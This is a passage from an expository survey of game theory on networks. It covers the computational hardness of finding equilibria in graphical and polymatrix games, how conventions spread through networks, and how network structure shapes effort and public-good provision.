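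PURIFY takes more players. In a simple version, two players each get 1 for copying u. The output v gets 1 for choosing 0 if both copies choose 0, and for choosing 1 otherwise. The output w gets 1 for choosing 1 if both copies choose 1, and for choosing 0 otherwise. If u always chooses the same action, the copies and both outputs choose it too. If u mixes, the copies may also mix, but independently, so at least one of "both choose 0" and "both choose 1" has probability at most 1/4. If "both choose 0" does, v expects at least 3/4 from action 1 and at most 1/4 from action 0, so at any tolerance below 1/2 it must always choose 1. Similarly, if "both choose 1" does, w must always choose 0. At least one output is therefore pure. Adding more copies lowers the 1/4 bound, so the gadget works at a higher tolerance.

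### How much tolerance makes a game easy

The table gives the resulting thresholds for games with two actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. "Hard" means PPAD-hard for every fixed tolerance in the range, and "easy" means a polynomial-time algorithm exists.

| Type of game | Plain equilibrium | Well-supported equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical | Hard below 1/2, easy from 1/2 | Hard below 1 |
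| Graphical, at most d players affect each player | | Hard below 1 − 2/(2ᵈ + 1), easy from there |
| Polymatrix | Hard below 0.088, easy from 0.191 | Hard below 1/3, easy from 1/3 |

Players in a graphical game can reach a plain 1/2-equilibrium by each tossing a coin to choose between their two actions. Each player then plays its better action half the time and loses at most 1 the other half, so its average loss is at most 1/2. Guaranteeing anything below 1/2 is PPAD-hard, so no fast algorithm can improve on coin tossing in all such games unless every problem in PPAD can be solved quickly.

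For well-supported equilibria, Deligkas and colleagues first find players with an action whose payoff is within the tolerance of the best, whatever their neighbours do. They fix those actions, repeat the search in the remaining game, and have each player still left toss a coin to choose between two actions. If two players affect each player, the tolerance threshold is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A remaining player faces four equally likely combinations of neighbours' actions. In at least one, action 0 is worse than action 1 by more than 0.6, because otherwise the algorithm would have fixed action 0. In the other three, action 0 is better by at most 1. Its average advantage is therefore less than (3 − 0.6)/4 = 0.6, and the same holds for action 1, so the player may use both.

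Polymatrix games are easier to approximate because a player's payoff is a sum of separate two-player games and cannot depend on combinations of neighbours' actions. For plain equilibria, there is still a gap between the tolerances known to be hard and those a fast algorithm can reach. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026), in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits*, narrowed it slightly in October by lowering the tolerance that a fast algorithm can reach from 0.2 to 0.191. Rubinstein proved in 2018 that finding a plain equilibrium is still PPAD-hard at some small fixed tolerance in polymatrix games where each player has only three neighbours.

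### Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists

Some games have no pure equilibrium, so it makes sense to ask whether a given game has one. Lampis and Lu cite an earlier proof that answering this question is NP-complete with two actions per player and degree three. The problem is in NP because anyone can check a proposed equilibrium quickly, one player at a time.

Matching pennies is useful in such proofs. One player stands for each variable in a logical formula and gets equal payoffs from both actions, so either action is a best response. Each condition in the formula has a checker, a player whose best response is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Each checker is attached to two more players, who play matching pennies if the checker chooses 0 and are indifferent if it chooses 1. If a condition fails, those two players have no stable pair of actions, so the game has a pure equilibrium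 exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Lampis and Lu use a gadget of this kind in their proof, with conditions that describe a network instead of a formula.

Even games that look much simpler can be hard in this sense. Dyer and Mohanaraj's *Pairwise Interaction Games* studies players who all play the same symmetric two-player game with each neighbour. A mixed equilibrium is trivial to find, because everyone can use the equilibrium strategy of the two-player game. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, this means choosing each action a third of the time. But deciding whether rock-paper-scissors on a network has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete.

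### Satisfying most of the players

It may be enough to satisfy nearly all the players. In the ring of five where each player wants to differ from the one before, leaving one player unsatisfied breaks the loop and makes the other four easy to satisfy. The hardness proofs described so far also depend on loops.

In 2016 Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that allowing a small enough fraction of failures does not make the problem easier in general. They called this PCP for PPAD, after the PCP theorem, which shows that satisfying nearly all the conditions of an NP-complete problem can be as hard as satisfying all of them. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the conjecture as follows: for some constants τ and γ greater than 0, it is PPAD-hard to find values for a generalised circuit that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − γ of its gates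 to within τ, even if no node feeds into more than two gates.

OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*, a manuscript dated 25 September 2026 and released on 6 October. "Quasilinear" means that the translation from End-of-Line enlarges the problem only by logarithmic factors, which is stronger than PPAD-hardness requires. Later papers still treat the statement as a conjecture. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's announcement but makes a result about markets conditional on the conjecture.

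Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that Babichenko and his co-authors had already shown what the conjecture implies for local games. If the conjecture holds, then for some small constants ε and δ, in polymatrix games with two actions and degree three, it is PPAD-hard to find a state where all but a fraction δ of the players are within ε of their best payoff.

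Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos asked how many players a fast algorithm can satisfy. Their method applies to graphical and polymatrix games where the number of actions is bounded and at most two others affect each player. It removes players until the rest fall into groups small enough to solve by exhaustive search, with no loops of influence between groups. It gives the removed players arbitrary actions, then solves the groups one at a time, always choosing one that no other unsolved group affects. Only the removed players may be left unsatisfied.

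The guaranteed share of satisfied players approaches three quarters as the number of players n grows, but slowly. The algorithm removes up to n/4 players to simplify the loops and up to another 4n/(λ + 1) to bring the groups down to λ players, where λ is the base-2 logarithm of n + 1, rounded down. With a million players, λ is 19, so the guarantee covers only 55% of them. It reaches 70% at about 6 × 10²³ players. These removal bounds are worst cases, so the algorithm may satisfy more players on a particular network.

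This is compatible with the conjecture, which concerns some small, unspecified fraction of failures. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that the fraction cannot be large. In generalised circuits, for example, a fast algorithm exists whenever more than a fifth of the gates may fail. They describe proving hardness for an explicit fraction as a major open problem.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changed

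PPAD-hardness and NP-completeness suggest that no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but they do not say how long the best algorithm must take. For that, researchers often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which said that solving 3SAT, the satisfiability problem for formulas with three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. In October 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

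2^O(n · log log n / √log n),

which also holds for formulas with any fixed number of variables per clause.

The new algorithms also apply to pure equilibria. In a game with two actions and degree three, a true-or-false variable can represent each player's action. A player's three neighbours have eight combinations of actions, and for each combination a single clause can rule out an action that is not a best response. The game becomes a formula with n variables and at most 8n clauses of four variables each. The algorithms can therefore decide whether a pure equilibrium exists, and count the pure equilibria, in less than exponential time. The saving appears only in very large games. With a million players and logarithms to base 2, log log n is about 4.3 and √log n is about 4.5, so they almost cancel.

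Lower bounds that rule out every subexponential algorithm lost their support when the hypothesis was refuted. Brunner and colleagues show that many still hold in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which they prove equivalent to the statement that 3SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any ε > 0. The new algorithms are too slow to refute the Satisfiability Hypothesis.

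Most of the results in this section do not depend on the ETH. The PPAD thresholds assume only that some problem in PPAD is hard, and the NP-completeness of pure equilibrium rules out a polynomial-time algorithm as long as P ≠ NP. Lampis and Lu's proof that the 2015 treewidth algorithm cannot be repaired assumes that FPT and W[1] differ, which could still be true if the ETH is false.

Lampis and Lu's other lower bounds rest on pw-SETH, the hypothesis that satisfiability cannot be solved in time (2 − ε)^pw, where pw is the formula's pathwidth. The new algorithms do not refute it, because their running time depends on the number of variables, which can be far larger than the pathwidth. The hypothesis has lost some support because the strong form of the ETH, which implies it, has been refuted. But a formula's pathwidth is always less than its number of variables, n, so an algorithm that refuted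 pw-SETH would also solve formulas with clauses of any length in time (2 − ε)ⁿ, up to polynomial factors. The hypothesis that this is impossible is still listed as open by Brunner and colleagues. Lampis and Lu also prove the converse of these lower bounds, so refuting pw-SETH would yield a faster way to find pure equilibria.

The PPAD version of the hypothesis is that End-of-Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where n is the length of the description of the two circuits. This version also stands, but narrowly. A formula of length about n can express that a node is the end of a path, so the new algorithms speed up End-of-Line as well. The tilde means that logarithmic factors in the exponent do not count. As Deng and colleagues point out, the new algorithms save no more than that, but a version of the hypothesis without the tilde would now be false.

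Several results depend on the PPAD version of the ETH. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, used it to show that the best known method for two-player games with many actions is close to optimal at some fixed tolerance. In graphical games where each agent has two actions, agents reach a 1/2-equilibrium by tossing a coin to choose between them. Deligkas and colleagues had conjectured that a fast algorithm could find a 1/2-equilibrium for any number of actions. Deng and colleagues show that, under the same hypothesis, no fast algorithm can do this, even in games of bounded degree.

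The refutation of the ordinary ETH affects one of two theorems in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026). The theorem on two-player games is unaffected because it relies on PCP for PPAD and the PPAD version of the ETH. The theorem on free games, a type of interactive proof, assumed the ordinary ETH. Its bound already allows for a small loss in the exponent, so the Satisfiability Hypothesis may be enough to restore it.

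### What hardness implies about agents

If agents following some simple rule always came close to a Nash equilibrium in a reasonable time, a computer could simulate them and so quickly solve every problem in PPAD. If PPAD contains problems that can't be solved quickly, then no such rule works in all local games. This is a serious objection to assuming that agents reach equilibrium just because each has only a few neighbours.

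The objection applies to the worst case, though. The hard games simulate circuits, with payoffs chosen to make players act as logic gates, and there is no evidence that shops or colleagues are arranged in this way. Many natural games have structure that makes them easier to solve. Dyer and Mohanaraj prove that if all players play the same two-action game with every neighbour, and take turns switching to best responses, they reach a pure equilibrium from any starting point within 3m moves on a network with m links. This bound depends on the game being the same on every link, since similar processes with different weights on the links can take exponential time.

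Hardness also describes how the amount of computation grows as the game gets larger. It does not prevent 20 people in an office, each choosing between two actions, from finding an equilibrium. A computer could check all 2²⁰ combinations of their actions in seconds, and the people might find one by trial and error.

Even an approximate equilibrium is hard to find in two-action graphical games, at any tolerance below half of the whole payoff range. For polymatrix games, hardness has been proved only for smaller tolerances. These results weaken the once-common argument that real agents need only come close to equilibrium, which was persuasive when the proofs covered only very small tolerances. If the PCP for PPAD conjecture holds, it also weakens the similar argument that a few discontented agents do no harm, though that argument would still have some force where a large minority may be discontented.

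Others respond that Nash equilibrium is the wrong prediction. Correlated equilibria can be computed in polynomial time in every graphical game, so hardness is no reason to doubt that agents could reach one. But requiring the correlated equilibrium to meet extra conditions can make the problem hard. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) considers correlated equilibria in which a player's expected payoff is the same whichever action it is told to take, as is true of every Nash equilibrium. Finding such a correlated equilibrium, even approximately, is PPAD-hard in polymatrix games with two actions per player.

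## Coordinating with neighbours: how a convention spreads or stays put

People who work together often need to use the same software, and drivers need to keep to the same side of the road. In these games actions are complements, so a pure equilibrium always exists and is easy to find. There are usually several, because any choice is good if everyone else has made it. The one a population reaches depends on the payoffs, the starting point and the shape of the network.

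### How many neighbours it takes

Suppose colleagues choose between two text editors, A and B, and each person must use the same editor with everyone. When two neighbours both use B, each gets 4. When both use A, each gets 3. Editor A can open files made in B, so an A user whose neighbour uses B still gets 2, but the B user gets 0. If a share p of a person's neighbours use A, the person's average payoff per neighbour is 3p + 2(1 − p) from A and 4(1 − p) from B. A is at least as good as B when 3p ≥ 2(1 − p), which means at least 40% of the person's neighbours use A.

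In general, let u(A, B) be the payoff from choosing A when a neighbour chooses B, and so on. A player is willing to choose A when the share of neighbours who do so is at least

q = [u(B, B) − u(A, B)] / [u(B, B) − u(A, B) + u(A, A) − u(B, A)].

A player loses L by choosing A instead of B with a neighbour who uses B, and gains G by choosing A instead of B with a neighbour who uses A. The fraction q is L/(L + G). The four payoffs affect a player's best response only through q.

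In *Contagion*, Morris (2000) asks when A can spread from a finite group to an infinite population. The network is connected, links run both ways, and no player has more than some fixed number of neighbours. At each step, all players play their best response to the previous step, choosing A if they are indifferent. Morris defines the network's contagion threshold as the largest q at which A can spread from some finite group to everyone.

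### Lines, grids and larger neighbourhoods

On a line, each player has two neighbours, so if q is at most one half, a player switches to A once one neighbour uses it. Two adjacent A users keep using A, and the players on either side switch to it, then the next two, and so on. On a ring of 100 players, a pair converts everyone in 49 steps. If q is above one half, a player switches only when both neighbours use A, so the pair converts no one. The contagion threshold of the line is therefore 1/2.

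On a square grid with four neighbours each, the threshold falls to 1/4. Blume (1993) works through this case in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, with players who revise one at a time in random order. If q is below 1/4, one neighbour using A is still enough to make a player switch, and two adjacent A users convert the whole grid. Even a lone A user converts the grid with probability 4/5. It returns to B if it revises first, but if any of its four neighbours revises first, that neighbour switches to A and the two form a stable pair.

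If the threshold for adopting A is between 1/4 and 1/2, a player needs two of its four neighbours to use A. A rectangle of A users doesn't shrink, because even its corner players have two neighbours inside it, and it doesn't grow, because a player just outside one of its sides has only one. Two rectangles can merge if they are close enough for a player between them to have a neighbour in each.

Larger neighbourhoods reduce this obstacle. If players on a grid also respond to their diagonal neighbours, a player beside a long flat edge has three of its eight neighbours across that edge, and Morris shows that the threshold is 3/8. The threshold approaches 1/2 as the neighbourhood grows. Blume calculates that if players respond to everyone within a distance of 5, and q is below 0.42, a disk of 636 A users can take over a grid of any size. If everyone responded to the whole population, A users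 would need to make up a share q of the population at the start, however large it was.

### Why nothing spreads above one half

Morris proves that no network of this kind has a contagion threshold above 1/2. The proof uses the number of links between A users and B users. If q is above 1/2, a player who switches to A has more neighbours who use A than neighbours who use B. The switch removes the player's links to A users from the count and adds the links to B users, so the count falls by at least one. A finite starting group has finitely many links to outsiders, and the count cannot fall below zero, so the spread must stop. If the starting group has 100 links to outsiders, at most 99 more players can switch, because in a connected infinite network at least one link between A users and B users always remains.

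Some networks have thresholds far below this limit. In a hierarchy where everyone has m subordinates and one superior, the threshold is 1/(m + 1). With three subordinates each, players have four neighbours and a threshold of 1/4, as on the grid. Morris shows that the threshold is close to 1/2 if two conditions hold. The number of players within n steps of any group grows more slowly than exponentially in n, and players far from the starting group all have roughly the same share of their neighbours on the side nearer to it. The hierarchy fails the growth condition, and the four-neighbour grid fails the uniformity condition.

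Real acquaintance networks probably fail the growth condition too. Morris cites Stanley Milgram's 1967 finding that two random Americans were typically about five acquaintances apart. If 200 million people stood in a circle and each knew only the 250 nearest on either side, the typical distance would be 200,000 acquaintances. But rapid growth does not always prevent contagion. When Morris adds a hierarchy to a line on which everyone has many local neighbours, the threshold can still be close to 1/2, as long as most of each player's links are local.

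### Cohesive groups and coexisting conventions

A group is p-cohesive if every member has at least a share p of its neighbours inside the group. If all members use B and each has more than a share 1 − q of its neighbours inside, no member will ever switch, even if everyone outside uses A. On the grid, the players on one side of a straight line form a 3/4-cohesive group, since those at the edge have three of their four neighbours inside. If they all start with B, they keep using it whenever q is above 1/4. Morris proves that only cohesive groups can stop A from spreading. If q is above the contagion threshold, then whatever finite group starts with A, the rest of the network contains an infinite group cohesive enough to keep using B.

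Two conventions can coexist in equilibrium if the A users form a q-cohesive group and the B users a (1 − q)-cohesive one. Suppose four people in a square block on the grid use editor A and everyone else uses B. Each person in the block has two neighbours of each kind, so they get 10 from A and would get 8 from B. Each person next to the block gets 12 from B and would get 9 from A, so nobody switches. On networks that meet the growth condition, Morris shows that such an equilibrium exists for every q between the contagion threshold and one minus the threshold. On the grid, that range is 1/4 to 3/4.

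Frozen blocks may be less common than this suggests, because the analysis so far assumes that A starts in one place. If every player on the grid has a small independent chance of starting with A, there may be a stray A user beside a block. A player next to both the stray and the block then has two neighbours using A and switches. The next player along that side switches for the same reason, and so on until the whole side uses A. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi which suggests that, with this kind of random start, A takes over whenever q is below 1/2.

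### Rare mistakes and the risk-dominant action

An action is risk-dominant if it is the best response to a neighbour who is equally likely to choose either action. A is risk-dominant when q is below 1/2. In the example, q is 0.4, so editor A is risk-dominant, although everyone would be better off if they all used B.

In 1993, Kandori, Mailath and Rob showed that occasional mistakes favour the risk-dominant action. In their model, any two players are equally likely to meet, and players usually choose a best response but make a mistake with a small probability ε. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, gives an example with 101 players and a q of 0.4. Moving the population from B to A takes 40 nearly simultaneous mistakes, and moving it back takes 60. If ε is small, 60 such mistakes are far less likely than 40, so in the long run the population spends almost all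 its time at A.

The long run may be too long to matter, however. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared this model with one in which players stand on a ring and meet only their k nearest neighbours on each side. Mistakes favour the risk-dominant action there too, but k adjacent mistakes are enough to start it spreading. Overturning A is much harder, because it takes at least one mistake in every stretch of k + 1 players. Weidenholzer gives the order of the expected wait before everyone uses A, including a later result of Ellison's for the grid:

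| Who meets whom | Order of the waiting time | With q = 0.4 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 101 players | ε^−(N−1)q | 10⁸⁰ periods |
| Ring, one neighbour on each side | ε^−1 | 100 periods |
| Ring, two neighbours on each side | ε^−2 | 10,000 periods |
| Grid, four neighbours | ε^−2 | 10,000 periods |

The last column omits constant factors, but these are far too small to explain the difference between the first row and the others. On the ring and the grid, the exponent does not depend on the number of players. Ellison concluded that history determines behaviour in large populations with uniform matching, whereas with local interaction the pull towards the risk-dominant action can take effect within a reasonable time.

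On the grid, A cannot spread by best responses alone when q is 0.4, but it can still spread quickly with occasional mistakes. Two mistakes at opposite corners of a small square lead the other two corners to switch to A, which creates a stable block. One more mistake beside the block then leads the rest of that side to switch. Because the block is stable, these further mistakes can come one at a time.

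Local interaction is faster only because it needs fewer mistakes. Blume shows that once enough players use A for best responses alone to spread it to the rest, it spreads faster under uniform matching. The remaining time then grows with the logarithm of the number of players, while on a grid A advances like a wave and the time grows with the length of the grid's side.

The prediction under uniform matching also depends on how mistakes arise. Bergin and Lipman objected that people may experiment more when they are dissatisfied. In Weidenholzer's version of their example, players make mistakes with probability ε when everyone uses A, but only ε² when everyone uses B, which gives everyone a higher payoff. Moving from B to A is then as unlikely as 80 mistakes of probability ε, while moving from A to B still takes 60, so B prevails in the long run. In a large population on a ring, A would still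 prevail, because a few mistakes establish it wherever they occur, and the number needed to overturn it grows with the population.

Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, used a different kind of noise, in which mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. A player who would gain g by choosing A instead of B chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where a higher β means less noise. In the editor example on a grid, a person with four B neighbours would lose 8 by choosing A, and a person with one A neighbour would lose 3. If β is 1, the first chooses A about 0.03% of the time and the second about 5%, so mistakes are concentrated around existing A users.

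This version has a simple long-run solution because the game has a potential function. In the example, the potential is 3 for every link between two A users plus 2 for every link between two B users. The long-run probability of each state is proportional to e raised to β times its potential. As β grows, almost all the probability falls on the state with the highest potential, where everyone uses A.

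Both kinds of noise can therefore leave a population with the worse convention. Weidenholzer describes a model by Ely in which the result reverses because players can choose whom they meet. Each player lives on one of two islands and meets only the people there. If everyone is on one island using A and one player moves to the other island and switches to B, the rest do best to follow and switch too. A no longer spreads by contact, because people who prefer B can leave instead of adapting.

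### Networks that slow the selection

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that the speed of the process depends more on how the links are arranged than on how few neighbours each agent has. Ellison's comparison of two extreme cases might suggest the opposite. They study Blume's kind of noise when mistakes are rare. To get from B to A, the population usually has to pass through states with a lower potential, and the waiting time grows exponentially with the depth of this dip along the route where it is shallowest.

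On a ring with one neighbour on each side, the first person to choose editor A breaks two links worth 2 each, so the potential falls by 4. When a neighbour of that person switches too, one link worth 2 is replaced by one worth 3, so the potential rises by 1, and it keeps rising as A spreads along the ring. The dip is 4 however many players the ring has. Montanari and Saberi prove that the dip also stays bounded as the population grows on any network, such as a grid, that fits into a space of fixed dimension with only short links.

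In a random network where everyone has k neighbours, the dip instead grows in proportion to the population if q is above 1/k, so the waiting time is exponential in the number of players. With four neighbours each and a q of 0.4, a grid of a million people would move to A in about the same time as a much smaller grid, but a random network of that size would in practice never move. This is because a large block on a grid has few links to outsiders relative to its size. In a random network, every group has many such links until it makes up a sizeable part of the population, so A users keep meeting B users and switching back.

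Adding long-range links to a grid, as in a "small-world" network, can also help preserve an old convention. If enough of the links reach far across the grid and the payoffs favour A only slightly, the wait for A to spread is again exponential. If most of the added links are short, A spreads at first, but small, tightly connected groups delay the last stages.

These results depend on players having two distinct actions. *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012) considers players who can choose any number on a scale and want it to be close to their neighbours' numbers. It finds that best responses settle faster when everyone is linked than on a ring. On both networks, players end up at the average of their initial opinions, so no group has to gain enough support to overturn an existing convention.

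### Conformists and rebels

*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) studies conformists, who get 1 for each neighbour who makes the same choice, and rebels, who get 1 for each neighbour who makes a different one. With two actions, a conformist and a rebel linked only to each other are playing matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. *Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) shows that the pair still has no pure equilibrium with more actions, because the rebel switches if their choices match and the conformist switches if they differ.

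The model also includes stubborn agents, who never change their action. Cao and colleagues can use them to represent players with other thresholds, which makes the model more general. For example, a player with four neighbours and a q of 0.4 uses A if at least two of them do. A conformist with the same four neighbours and a stubborn fifth who always uses A behaves identically, since two ordinary neighbours and the stubborn one make a majority of five.

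Cao and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if any of these conditions holds:

- No conformist is linked to a rebel.
- For one of the two actions, every conformist has at least half of its neighbours among the other conformists and the stubborn agents who use that action.
- The rebels can divide into two camps, one for each action, so that at least half of each rebel's neighbours are rebels in the opposite camp or stubborn agents who use the opposite action.

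Under the second condition, all conformists can choose the same action and have no reason to switch, whatever the rebels do. The rebels then play only against each other and against conformists whose actions are fixed. This game has a potential function and therefore a pure equilibrium. The third condition works the same way with the roles reversed. Rebels on their own have a pure equilibrium even on an odd ring, where Neary's example had none, because each link matters equally to both players.

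In networks at the other extreme, every link joins a conformist to a rebel. Pei and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium with m actions then requires every player's number of neighbours to be divisible by m. In equilibrium, a conformist matches at least 1/m of its neighbours and a rebel at most 1/m. Each matching link involves one conformist and one rebel, so both groups have the same total number of matches, which is possible only if every player matches exactly 1/m of its neighbours. Divisibility is not always sufficient. With two actions, a ring of four alternating conformists and rebels has a pure equilibrium but a ring of six does not, although every player has two neighbours in both.

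Pei and colleagues give exact conditions for a pure equilibrium to exist on some networks. On a line or ring with at least three actions, one exists if and only if every conformist has a neighbour who is a conformist or stubborn. If everyone is linked to everyone, adding one player can change whether a pure equilibrium exists. For example, with two actions, three conformists and five rebels have no pure equilibrium, but adding a sixth rebel creates one, in which the conformists and two rebels choose one action and the other four rebels choose the other. On trees, an algorithm similar to TreeNash can determine whether a pure equilibrium exists.

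Large random networks almost never have a pure equilibrium if players of each type are placed at random. Cao and colleagues prove this for two actions in sparse networks, and Pei and colleagues extend it to more actions and many other random networks. Both proofs rely on finding a linked conformist and rebel whose other neighbours are all stubborn and evenly split between the actions. The stubborn neighbours' influences cancel out, so the conformist wants to match the rebel, the rebel wants to differ from the conformist, and one of them always wants to switch. A single such pair rules out a pure equilibrium, and one almost certainly appears as the network grows. The other players might still be settled, so the theorem does not imply that large populations are unstable as a whole.

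Cao and colleagues use differential equations to approximate the share of each type choosing each action, and the results matched their simulations of 1,000 players fairly well. In these equations, lasting cycles can occur only if the number of links between conformists and rebels is more than 2√(CR), where C is the number of links among conformists and R the number among rebels. If C is 900 and R is 400, cycles require more than 1,200 links between the two types. With fewer, the equations have stable states in which all the conformists choose the same action.

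## Effort and public goods among neighbours

People often choose how much of something to do, such as how many hours to study or how many plots to use for testing a new seed. In the standard models of these choices, best responses are linear, meaning that each extra unit from a neighbour changes a player's best choice by a fixed amount. Economists can then write the equilibrium as a formula that shows how a player's place in the network affects its behaviour.

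### Effort as a count of walks

Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks. Wanted*, solved the case of complements. In the simplest version of their model, player i chooses an effort xᵢ of at least 0 and gets

xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 + a · xᵢ · (the total effort of i's neighbours).

This is highest when xᵢ equals 1 plus a times the neighbours' total. The earlier example of three students in a row has this form, with a = 0.5.

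Each neighbour's effort is also 1 plus a times the total effort of that neighbour's own neighbours. Substituting this into i's best response, again and again, gives

xᵢ = 1 + a·w₁ + a²·w₂ + a³·w₃ + …,

where wₖ is the number of k-step walks that start at i. A walk follows links and may turn back or revisit players. The student at one end of the row has one walk of one step, two of two steps (on to the far end or back to the start), two of three steps, four of four steps and so on. The sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + …, which comes to 3 hours. Sociologists call this discounted count of walks Bonacich centrality, and they used it to measure status and power before economists connected it with equilibrium.

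The sum is finite only if a is less than 1 divided by the network's largest eigenvalue. A number λ is an eigenvalue of a network if one can assign each player a number, not all zero, so that the numbers of every player's neighbours add up to λ times the player's own. In the row of three, the numbers 1, √2 and 1 satisfy this with λ = √2, the largest eigenvalue, so a must be below about 0.71. Above that level, each round of responses raises effort further, and there is no equilibrium unless something such as the length of the day limits effort.

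Ballester and colleagues also let each player's effort slightly discourage everyone else's, as when criminals learn from their friends but compete for the same targets. This reduces all efforts by the same factor, so each player's share of total effort still depends only on its centrality.

### The key player

Ballester and colleagues define the key player as the person whose removal would reduce total effort the most, for example in a network of criminals. Removing player i eliminates every walk that passes through i. The discounted number of these walks is b²/m, where b is i's centrality and m is the discounted number of walks that start and end at i. Squaring b pairs each walk into i with each walk out of i, so it counts a walk once for every visit the walk makes to i. Dividing by m corrects for the repeats.

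In one example with 11 players, there are two groups of five, and the members of each group are all linked to one another. The eleventh player connects the groups through links to two members of each.

| Player | Links | Effort, a = 0.1 | Fall in total if removed | Effort, a = 0.2 | Fall in total if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 4 | 1.75 | 2.92 | 8.33 | 41.67 |
| Member linked to the bridge | 5 | 1.88 | 3.28 | 9.17 | 40.33 |
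| Other member | 4 | 1.72 | 2.79 | 7.78 | 32.67 |

When a is 0.1, the most active players are also the key players. When a is 0.2, long walks matter more and the bridge becomes the key player, although it exerts less effort than its contacts. Without it, the groups no longer raise each other's effort, and total effort falls from about 92 to 50.

Choosing several people to remove one at a time may not reduce total effort the most. With a = 0.2, removing the bridge and then one of its contacts leaves a total effort of 35. Removing the best pair, one contact from each group, leaves 24.

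These calculations assume that the remaining players keep the same links. If they form new links to replace those they lost, the fall could be much smaller. A planner may also prefer to change people's incentives. In *Stochastic Graphon Games with Interventions*, Neuman and Tuschmann (2025) consider a planner who divides a fixed budget among all players to raise their average welfare. They study dense networks, where the number of neighbours grows with the population, and prove that the best plan for an infinite population is close to the best plan for a large finite one.

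### Sharing a public good

When a farmer tests a new seed, the neighbours can learn from the result without paying for it. The test is a public good, and farmers have less reason to run their own tests if their neighbours run many. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, study substitutes of this kind, with the best response

xᵢ = max(0, 1 − δ · the total amount that i's neighbours provide).

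Each player wants one unit in all, and each unit a neighbour provides replaces δ units of the player's own provision, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Several games, including one in which firms choose how much to produce of similar products, have this best response and therefore the same equilibria.

In a star with one centre and four leaves, if everyone provides something, the centre gives (1 − 4δ)/(1 − 4δ²) and each leaf gives (1 − δ)/(1 − 4δ²). With δ = 0.2, the centre gives about 0.24 and each leaf about 0.95. When δ is at least 0.25, the leaves together provide all that the centre wants, so with δ = 0.3 the centre gives nothing and each leaf gives 1. With δ = 1 there are two equilibria, one in which only the leaves give and one in which only the centre does.

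An equilibrium exists on every network, because amounts can vary continuously. For example, on the ring of five, where Neary's two-action game had no pure equilibrium, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gives 1/(1 + 2δ).

### The lowest eigenvalue

Bramoullé and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique if δ is less than 1/|λ|, where λ is the network's lowest eigenvalue, which is negative on any network with links. Their proof uses a potential function, which is the sum of all amounts, minus half the sum of their squares, minus δ times the sum over all links of the product of the two linked agents' amounts. When δ is below the threshold, this function is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, which is the only equilibrium.

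The star's lowest eigenvalue, −2, helps determine whether a disturbance dies out. Suppose that everyone is providing something, and a disturbance raises the centre's amount by 2 small units and lowers each leaf's by 1. The leaves' total falls by 4, so the centre's best response rises by 4δ, and each leaf's falls by 2δ. Every response is 2δ times the original disturbance, so the disturbance dies out if δ is below 1/2 and grows if δ is above 1/2.

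The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. The star has a unique equilibrium for every δ below 1, because the leaves would all stop giving only if the centre gave at least 1/δ, which is more than it would ever want to give. On regular networks, where everyone has the same number of neighbours, the condition is both sufficient and necessary. *A Variational Approach to Network Games* (Melo, 2018) extends the approach to payoffs that need not follow a particular formula, by comparing the lowest eigenvalue with the concavity of payoffs and the strength of interaction.

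The lowest eigenvalue is far from zero when the players divide into two sides, with many links between the sides and few within them. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six players with three neighbours each. In the first, each player is linked to all three players on the other side, and the lowest eigenvalue is −3. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with each corner linked to its counterpart, and its lowest eigenvalue is −2. In both networks, it is an equilibrium for everyone to give 1/(1 + 3δ).

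With δ = 0.4, this equilibrium is unstable on the two-sided network. If everyone on one side gives 0.01 more, everyone on the other gives 0.012 less, the first side then gives 0.0144 more, and so on until one side provides everything. On the prism, the equilibrium is stable because players who respond to the same neighbour are often linked to each other and split the adjustment between them. In general, if δ exceeds 1/|λ|, every stable equilibrium has at least one player who gives nothing.

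Long-distance links can concentrate effort. Bramoullé and colleagues start with two towns of four firms, with the firms in each town linked in a ring, and add four links. If every firm gains a partner in the other town, the network's lowest eigenvalue is −3. If only two firms in each town gain distant partners and the other two in each town are linked to each other, it is about −2.24. With δ = 0.4, every stable outcome in the first case leaves some firms doing no research, while in the second case every firm does some.

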